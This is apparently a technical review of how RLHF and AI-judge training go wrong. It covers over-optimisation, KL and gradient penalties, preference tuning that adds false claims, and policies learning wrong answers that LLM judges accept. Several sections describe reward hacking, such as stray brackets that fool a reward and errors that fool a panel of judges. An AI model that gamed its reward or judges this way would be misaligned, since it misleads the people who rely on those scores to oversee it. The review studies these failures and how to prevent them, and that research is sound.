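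In creative writing, the KL penalty can cancel the benefit of training. Motwani and colleagues' best method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, but only 50.5% once they added the penalty. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar problem when training with a reward based mainly on a learned measure of style. Penalty weights of 0.002 or more limited the reward, and training often deteriorated partway through anyway. A weight of 0.0005 did slightly better than no penalty.

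Early stopping takes almost no extra computing, but developers have to know when to stop. They can't tell from the training score, as the numerical example shows, so they need a second measure of quality that the policy is not being trained to maximise. Motwani and colleagues' figure of 100 steps applied to their own model and task, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

Gradient regularisation takes a different approach, based on the idea that tricks which fool a reward are often fragile. If adding a few brackets turns a low score into a high one, the high score sits on a narrow peak, and a slightly different policy would lose it. Ackermann and colleagues therefore penalise steepness:

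$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ measures how fast that reward changes as the parameters change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the extra term, the method computes the gradient twice, the second time with slightly shifted parameters. In one set of runs, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Writing the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the second gradient added about 1% to the total time.

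The method had the best accuracy in every column of the table. It also did best on general instructions, where a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. However, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences for that experiment and judged the results, so any feature it wrongly rated highly would have counted as an improvement.

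Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, and that their method might then lead the policy there. One example could be a reassuring phrase that raises the score of almost any answer. They did not see this happen, but they measured accuracy and win rates and did not count stock phrases.

### Renewing the reward and cleaning the data

Developers can collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, instead of holding the policy back. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final reward. At $d = 10$ in the numerical example, four rounds would raise the true reward from 1.39 to 4.17. This assumes that each new reward model is as useful as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up to $d$.

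Actual gains have been more modest. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. After one round, reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive, but most methods gained little after the third round and some over-optimisation remained.

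The best results came from keeping all the old labels and restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round. Training the reward model therefore takes more compute every round, and the policy loses what it learned in the previous one. Restarting matters because policies that continued from their own over-optimised versions got worse again and did not recover.

AI labels make new rounds much cheaper, and when a judge scores answers directly, there is no reward model to retrain. But in Wolf and colleagues' simulation the labels were correct by definition, so each round brought the reward closer to the truth. A real judge makes mistakes, and querying it again doesn't remove them. The model that produced brackets and HTML tags did so even though it was trained on fresh judgements throughout.

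Changing what the judge looks for may help with this. Motwani and colleagues' method starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with the newest criterion getting half of the total weight. The judge also compares stories in pairs instead of giving them absolute scores. Entropy stayed at 93% of its initial value, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric. Professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time. The drawback is that the method needs many comparisons, since eight stories make 28 pairs for every criterion.

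A direct penalty on repetition is simpler. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) used one to stabilise the training of a mathematics model without a KL penalty. The deduction was larger the earlier the repetition began. That model did not train on AI feedback, so reinforcement learning can cause collapse into repetitive text even without it. A repetition penalty catches repeated closing lines but would miss a stock phrase that appears only once in each answer.

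If the fault is already in the supervised data, as Zhang concluded, these changes to the reward don't address its source, and a KL penalty would keep the policy close to a model that already has the fault. Zhang proposes removing repeated emojis and irrelevant text from the rewritten answers before fine-tuning, perhaps with another model such as GPT-3.5. This would require an extra pass over every example and rely on a second model to decide what counts as noise. Zhang left testing it to future work.

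## How longer answers and unfamiliar facts add false claims

Training can lead a model to add false details while its text stays fluent and well organised, which makes the errors harder to spot than repeated closing lines or stray brackets. This can happen when training rewards the model for writing more than it reliably knows, or teaches it to state facts it never learned. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found both problems in experiments on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Llama 2 is several generations old, so their figures are dated, but they measured each stage of training separately, which shows which stages introduced false claims.

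### What preference tuning did to Llama 2's biographies

Their baseline followed Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method, with Llama 2 70B judging its own answers. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. They then had the fine-tuned model answer about 20,000 new instructions and score its answers for helpfulness, and used the scores to make 18,454 DPO pairs.

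To test accuracy, they asked for biographies of 183 people from Min and colleagues' test set and automatically checked the atomic claims against Wikipedia. In the table, "false" means that Wikipedia didn't support the claim.

| Llama 2 70B, biographies | Correct claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
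| After preference tuning | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |

Preference tuning added a net 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones to the average biography, so about 70% of the added claims were false. On general instructions, an automatic evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo, still preferred the tuned model's answers 73% of the time.

The supervised stage lowered precision more, by 8.4 points against 2.4, and almost doubled the number of false claims. This comparison is less well controlled, though, because only the original model's prompt included five example biographies, which may have kept its answers short.

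Lin and colleagues also used two sets of factual instructions on other subjects, Alpaca Fact and FAVA. The table shows the changes from SFT to preference tuning:

| Test set | Precision | Correct claims added | False claims added | False share of added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7 to 42.3 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 70% |
| Alpaca Fact | 38.6 to 41.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 47% |
| FAVA | 54.4 to 52.9 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 13% |

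False claims per answer rose on all three sets, but precision fell on only two. On Alpaca Fact, slightly more than half of the added claims were correct. That was better than the model's earlier average, so precision rose even though each answer contained between five and six more false claims. On FAVA, precision fell although nearly all the added claims were correct. This can happen because the score averages the precision of each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one.

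Human feedback doesn't seem to prevent the problem. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta trained with human feedback on its own data, made 43.6 false claims per biography and had a precision of only 33.2. Because it differs from the baseline in many other ways, comparing the two can't show which kind of feedback is worse.

### Why a helpfulness score rewards unchecked detail

The baseline used Yuan and colleagues' scoring prompt, which has no separate point for accuracy. An exact date or a university's name makes a biography look more complete and expert, even if it is wrong.

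A small calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that one more claim adds $g$ to an answer's score if the judge accepts it and subtracts $c$ if the judge recognises it as false. The claim is true with probability $p$, and the judge recognises a share $d$ of false claims and never rejects a true one. The expected change in the score is then

$$\Delta = g - (1-p)\,d\,(g+c).$$

Suppose $g$ and $c$ are equal. If the judge catches every false claim ($d = 1$), adding a claim raises the expected score only when the claim is more likely true than false. If the judge catches 80% of false claims, adding a claim raises the expected score when it has more than a 37.5% chance of being true, and at 50%, any chance of being true is enough. A model that judges its own answers probably has a low $d$ for the details it guessed, since it lacks the knowledge to check them.

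A preference for longer answers makes this worse. Human annotators and reward models both have it, even when quality is held constant, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning. DPO uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is a sum over tokens, so if the preferred answers are systematically longer, the updates push the policy towards long answers. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the average log-probability per token instead.

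*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used a newer judge, GPT-4o, and found that training on its preferences produced answers about 200 characters longer than training on a simple rule that preferred the larger model's answer. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers is the probable cause, but it did not test this separately.

### Longer answers use up the reliable facts

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of length without training a model. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words and checked each claim against Wikipedia, then against Google Search if Wikipedia didn't support it. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For subjects other than people, such as Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

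They tested three possible causes:

- **Errors leading to further errors.** They put a mistake into the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date, and let GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate, against 90.8% without the planted mistake.
- **Too much preceding text.** GPT-4o wrote a 200-word section on a person's career after an earlier section of varying length. The career section stayed at about 92.5% however long the earlier section was.
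- **Running out of facts.** GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a life or 200 words on each of two parts. Splitting the words between two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

Only the third test showed a clear effect. This is consistent with a model producing the facts it learned best first and less certain details later.

The effect was modest in GPT-4o. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 10% of the claims in the extra 400 words were unsupported. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, which used the same set of 183 people, 70% of the added claims were unsupported. The two figures are not directly comparable because Zhao and colleagues also searched Google, which finds support for more true claims. But a difference this large suggests that a much higher proportion of the claims added by a longer answer are unsupported when the model knows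 little about its subject.

Examples from Llama 2 show the same pattern. When Lin and colleagues asked for a biography of Ji Sung, who appears often in the training data, all their models wrote detailed and mostly correct text. For the much less well-known Marianne McAndrew, the preference-tuned model wrote just as confidently but got many facts wrong, while the SFT model wrote a fairly short answer.

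### Imitating facts without the evidence for them

An obvious way to improve accuracy is to train on more accurate text. Lin and colleagues tried this in a pilot study with Llama 2 7B. For each of 495 people, the model wrote ten biographies from memory and ten more with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, but training on them made the model worse when it later wrote without retrieval about other people:

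| Llama 2 7B, biographies | Correct claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Original model with retrieved passages | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO, its own more accurate biographies preferred | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO, retrieval-assisted biographies preferred | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

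The model in the last row made 12.9 more false claims and 1.7 fewer correct ones per biography than it did before any tuning.

Suppose a training biography gives someone's exact date of birth. The model that wrote it could copy the date from a passage, but the model in training is given only the person's name and the finished text. It can memorise that date, which is useless for anyone else, or it can learn that biographies contain exact dates. If it learns the general pattern, it will produce plausible dates for new people whose birth dates it hasn't learned. DPO strengthens this pattern because it also makes the model's own, less detailed or differently worded biographies less likely.

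The experiment doesn't quite establish this explanation. The preferred and rejected biographies came from different set-ups, so they probably differed in style as well as in unfamiliar facts, and DPO could have pushed the model towards any of those differences. The researchers also treated every retrieval-assisted biography as the better one, without having a judge compare the pairs. The same problem could still arise with AI feedback whenever the preferred answers come from a model that knows more or can search.

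### What a model falls back on when it doesn't know

More direct evidence that models imitate in this way comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Their idea is that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning one good "blind guess" for all of them:

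$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ (a target answer or a reward), and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ is a single distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. In supervised training, the best such distribution matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

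They tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only the unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice experiment, the answers to these examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the mix of answers in its own unfamiliar examples. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

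The same held for abstention. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's abstentions no longer depended on how familiar the questions were.

In reinforcement learning, the reward affects how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. In one set-up, a correct answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A random guess among four options was therefore worth $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average, better than the $-3$ for abstaining, and the model guessed. When abstaining lost no points, the model learned to abstain.

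Reward models also guess when material is unfamiliar, and this matters more for training on feedback. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 2 7B to score biographies and plot summaries. An automatic fact-checker labelled the training answers for both, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. The standard reward model was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5. Some of these were correct on subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar material high scores, and later gave them to false claims as well. The "conservative" reward model was trained on Llama 2's own answers, which were usually wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to give such answers low scores.

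The table gives the share of claims that were true after training:

| Task | SFT only | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Training with either reward model improved on SFT. The conservative reward model did better mainly because it led to fewer false claims, while the number of true claims was about the same for both. The SFT model invented a small yellow dog and his owner when asked about *Sam and Friends*, while the model trained with the conservative reward described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

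The two sets of training answers differed in whether they matched the reward model's knowledge. The same checker labelled both sets, so better labelling does not explain the gap. But each reward model was used for only one task, and reward models for general helpfulness may behave differently.

### Learning new facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They first asked the model each question with ten different prompts, collecting the most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned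 the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training. Across all the runs, a linear formula described test accuracy well:

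$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had fitted, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about four points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training only on unknown facts did much more damage. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on facts that the original model had always got right.

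Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented much of this. With half the training set unknown, accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8%, and it remained there after 50 passes. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of questions. Compared with training without abstention, the share of all questions it got right fell from 43% to about 36%, and the share it got wrong fell from 57% to about 22%.

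Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short answers and with supervised training alone, and left DPO for future work. Their result may not explain much of what happened in *FLAME*, where supervised training made only about three passes over the data. The number of passes is a rough guide because the two experiments used different learning rates and data, but it suggests that the Llama 2 baseline copied the length and detail of human answers more than it forgot old facts.

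### A different explanation from newer models

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts lowered the smallest model's accuracy on other known facts from 93% to 78%, while training only on known facts did not lower it. The larger models showed the same pattern.

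They then asked whether the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. If it had, the form of the new facts shouldn't matter. They taught the model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, names that were part realistic and part code had an effect in between, and accuracy fell more when the model's internal representations of the names were more similar to those of real cities.

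This suggests that similar facts interfere with each other. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. A random code has a very different representation, so it hardly affects the answer for Milan.

Interference explains the forgetting better than imitation does, but a model may still guess blindly about unfamiliar facts. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions that the model had previously answered correctly. Kang and colleagues studied a model's output about facts it had never learned, which is closer to the invented details in biographies of obscure people.

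The newer work also uses self-distillation to teach a model new facts with less forgetting. This method freezes a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then penalises the model as its output probabilities move away from the copy's, much as the KL penalty does in reinforcement learning. With self-distillation, the model's score on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and it learned almost as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers also preserved old facts, but the model learned hardly any new ones.

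Both methods also preserved accuracy better than standard training did in ordinary instruction tuning on 15,000 examples. Standard training ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. Instruction-following scores were 50.5% for standard training, 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training. These tests again used supervised training, so it is still unknown whether the methods would reduce false claims after preference tuning.

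### FLAME's remedy

Lin and colleagues' remedy changes both stages, but only for instructions that need factual knowledge. The baseline SFT model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 training instructions as factual. For these, the researchers replaced the human answers with ones that the original model had written from memory, after seeing five similar questions with human answers. They kept the human answers for the rest, such as requests for stories.

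In the preference stage, the model still scored helpfulness, but a second score measured the share of an answer's claims supported by retrieved Wikipedia passages. For each factual instruction, the most and least accurate of the sampled answers became an extra DPO pair. The researchers discarded pairs whose helpfulness scores differed by more than half a point, so that training for accuracy would not reduce helpfulness. This left 4,211 factuality pairs alongside 18,603 helpfulness pairs.

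The remedy raised biography precision from 42.3 to 47.9. Lin and colleagues also tested each change alone:

| Answers to factual prompts in SFT | DPO pairs | Correct claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Human-written | Helpfulness and factuality | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9 |
| Model's own | Helpfulness | 24.0 | 28.7 | 46.3 |
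| Model's own | Helpfulness and factuality | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

Changing the supervised answers helped more than adding factuality pairs. After the supervised stage alone, the model trained on its own answers made 7.3 fewer false claims per biography than the one trained on human answers, and only 1.2 fewer correct claims.

Even with the remedy, preference tuning made answers less accurate. Precision fell from 49.5 after the new supervised stage to 47.9 after DPO, and false claims rose from 19.5 to 28.5. The published win rate against the baseline was 51.2%, which suggested no loss of helpfulness, but the rate was only 37.7% in a later reproduction.

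Training on factuality pairs alone led to fewer false claims than training on the combined pairs, but it made the answers less helpful. When the usual SFT model was trained this way, its biographies averaged 23.9 false claims with a precision of 47.1, and its answers won 40.8% of helpfulness comparisons with the baseline.

### Repeating the test

Amatya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pipeline on the same Llama 2 70B, with substitutes for the unreleased reward models. Ordinary preference tuning again lowered precision on biographies, from 53.9 to 51.6. It also lowered precision on Alpaca Fact slightly, from 44.3 to 43.7, whereas the original experiment had found a rise. The full remedy scored 54.2 on biographies, 2.6 points above ordinary preference tuning, compared with a lead of 5.6 points in the original experiment.

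Tests on newer models have mixed results. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary DPO on preferences from people and models. GPT-4o mini rated the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10, and they counted any score below 5 as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose in five models and fell in two. For example, it rose from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B and fell from 42.4% to 30.2% in Qwen3-8B.

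Length may have little to do with these rises. The researchers had added deliberately false answers to the training data and rebalanced it, and in some pairs the preferred answer was the false one. When they swapped the labels in those pairs and ran ordinary DPO again, the rate returned to about its original level or below in all four retested models whose rate had risen. In Qwen2-7B it dropped to 17.6%. Wrong preferences were therefore enough to explain the increase in these models, but the experiment does not show how often such preferences occur in unaltered data.

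### Would controlling for length remove the effect?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this directly by training one model with an ordinary judge and another with a length-controlled judge, then comparing their false claims. The figures in *FLAME* allow a rough estimate of length's effect. Preference tuning made the biographies 22% longer and increased the number of claims by 24%, so the number of claims per word barely rose. Shortening the tuned biographies to their earlier length and removing true and false claims in proportion would leave 28.6 of the 35.0 false claims, compared with 26.8 before tuning. Length would then account for 6.4 of the 8.2 added false claims, or nearly 80%.

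That estimate assumes that a model trained with a length-controlled judge would write the same text, only shorter. The model might instead pack more claims into each sentence, because a judge that can't check a detail may still score a specific answer above a vague one of the same length.

Answers can also contain fewer false claims without being much shorter. When Lin and colleagues added factuality pairs to the baseline's preference data, answers on Alpaca Fact were 4% shorter and contained 17% fewer false claims and about the same number of correct ones.

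Two later attempts to control length were not encouraging, though neither changed the judge. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on the Ling models, describes adding a length penalty to DPO. Answers became shorter, but overall performance did not improve, and ordinary DPO did better on mathematics and coding. The comparison does not separate factual accuracy from other aspects of performance.

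*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) measures the factual precision of a method that selects for answers whose individual claims agree with the model's other answers to the same question. Adjusting the rejected answers to be closer in length to the preferred ones increased the number of claims but lowered precision.

Rewarding accuracy can instead teach a model trained with DPO to write very little, because the most precise answers tend to be short. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths when it used VeriScore to choose the more accurate one.

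## Why judges accept plausible errors, and how training exploits this

If a judge seldom detects false claims, a policy can raise its score by adding claims that are probably false. Judges often miss such claims because they have no source to check them against. A judge given only a question and an answer can use recall and reasoning, but beyond that it can assess only whether the answer looks right. A false birth date looks much like a true one, and a wrong sum at the end of a tidy calculation is easy to miss.

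Training then raises the probability of the answers the judge accepted, including the wrong ones, so a growing share of the policy's errors are of the kind the judge misses.

### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

Suppose that a share $a$ of the policy's answers is correct. The judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct answers (its true-positive rate) and a share $f$ of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Its overall acceptance rate is

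$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Subtracting the real accuracy gives the gap between how good the answers appear and how good they are:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t).$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. Since $f$ can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, the gap is at most $1-a$. A policy that is right 90% of the time can look at most 10 percentage points better than it is, but one that is right 20% of the time can look up to 80 points better.

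Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derived this limit and tested it by training Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems. Before training, the model answered 20.9% of the test questions correctly. As a judge, it accepted 96.4% of its correct answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones:

$$p = 0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.$$

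The judge therefore accepted about 72% of all answers, and most of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Accepted and rejected answers to the same question became DPO pairs. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and had it return only a final answer and a short trace, which kept accuracy low on questions it could otherwise solve. A separate check compared the final answers with the correct ones, but its results were not used in training.

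On the 1,319 test questions, the acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The final gap between the two was 0.735, close to the limit of about 0.79.

The starting figures help explain why accuracy didn't improve. Wrong answers made up 72% of those the judge accepted and 97% of those it rejected. If we paired accepted and rejected answers at random, both answers would be wrong in about 70% of the pairs. The real proportion was probably higher, because a hard question tends to produce several wrong answers. Such pairs can teach the model which errors the judge accepts, but not how to solve the problem.

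To confirm that the answers had changed and not just the judge, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge both sets of answers. In a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The wrong answers it accepted after training were neatly structured but had wrong arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those it accepted from before, so a bias towards length does not explain the rise.

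A control run used the same questions and training method, but answers were marked as preferred when their final number was correct. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed almost the same. This suggests that the judge's verdicts, not DPO itself, inflated the acceptance rate.

The size of the gap depended heavily on how often the policy was right to begin with:

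| Policy and task | Starting accuracy | Upper limit of gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

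With reasoning allowed, the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers. The judge still accepted more than half of them. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, showed no inflation because the judge's acceptance rate was slightly below the model's real accuracy.

Results also varied between runs and models. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B showed a weaker effect. It was a stricter judge at the start, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers.

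The same gap can appear without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one the model rated best. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the gap between judged and real success from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

If a model's errors exploited only its own peculiarities as a judge, a different judge would catch them. Zhou gave the 4B model's wrong answers to several others, without training any of them:

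| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. After training, a panel that required all three judges to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the 56.8% that Llama accepted alone. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47% ($0.906 \times 0.568 \times 0.918$). It accepted more because an error that looks right to one judge tends to look right to the others.

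Zhou models this with a shared plausibility signal $s$. Take two judges that accept a wrong answer of plausibility $s$ with probabilities $u(s)$ and $v(s)$, and that otherwise err independently. The share of wrong answers that both accept is

$$\mathbb{E}[u\,v] = \mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \mathrm{Cov}(u, v).$$

The first term on the right is the rate we would expect from fully independent judges. If both probabilities rise with $s$, the covariance can't be negative, so the pair accepts at least that many wrong answers and usually more. For example, suppose half of a policy's errors are plausible, and two judges each accept 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each judge accepts half of all errors, so if the judges were fully independent, both would accept the same error 25% of the time. The actual rate is 41%, since $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$. If training makes every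 error plausible, the rate rises to 81%.

After training with the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when uncertain hardly helped. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only a match. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the model's answer was still visible in the prompt. This test used 128 questions, so that rate means the judge accepted about one wrong answer.

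Hiding the policy's answer while the judge worked gave nearly the same result on the full test set. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. If a judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so

$$f \le 1 - c,$$

where $c$ is the judge's own accuracy on those questions. Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of about 0.93 when it solved them, which puts the limit at 0.07. The simple instruction to recompute had a false-positive rate ten times as high, which suggests that seeing the policy's answer had influenced the judge's own calculation.

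When Zhou used the hidden-answer verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy still didn't improve much. The method stops the reward from favouring convincing errors, but it can't teach a policy to solve problems in a format that prevents reasoning.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to the method. The judge could solve 93% of the questions, while the policy, the same model without room to reason, solved about 20%. In ordinary training the judge and policy would be closer in ability and share more mistakes. On the coding problems, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work.

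### Do better judges prevent the problem?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies with reinforcement learning on the same kind of mathematics problems, this time with separate, frozen judges and with reasoning allowed. There were 12 pairings of policy and judge, and none used a KL penalty. Each judge gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning first. The table shows seven of the pairings, with results on test questions before training and after 150 steps:

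| Judge | Policy | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.33 to 0.02 | 62% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 to 0.09 | 68% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.33 to 0.25 | 57% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.33 to 0.33 | 47% to 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.61 to 0.43 | 78% to 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.61 to 0.59 | 69% to 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.61 to 0.61 | 66% to 78% |

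The weakest judges ended up accepting almost everything, while accuracy collapsed. Accuracy held steady under the 7B judge, but during training the share of wrong answers that judge accepted rose from 16% to 47% for the smaller policy and from 22% to 54% for the larger one.

Rewarding correct final answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 0.054, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.096. The same method could therefore improve accuracy with a better reward than the judges' verdicts. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge may reflect the short training. Short training doesn't explain its collapse under the weakest judges, because its accuracy barely changed with the correct-answer reward.

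The accepted answers were ordinary wrong solutions, written fluently. In a sample of 220, the first error was most often a faulty plan (127), followed by an arithmetic mistake (54) and a misread quantity (28). In one answer that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

A judge's reliability depends on more than its size. Late in training with the 0.5B policy, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, while an 8B Llama judge accepted 76% and a 7B OLMo judge 89%. Errors carried over between judges less than in Zhou's experiment. The errors a policy learned from the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled a 3B Llama judge, but those learned from the larger Qwen judges sometimes did.

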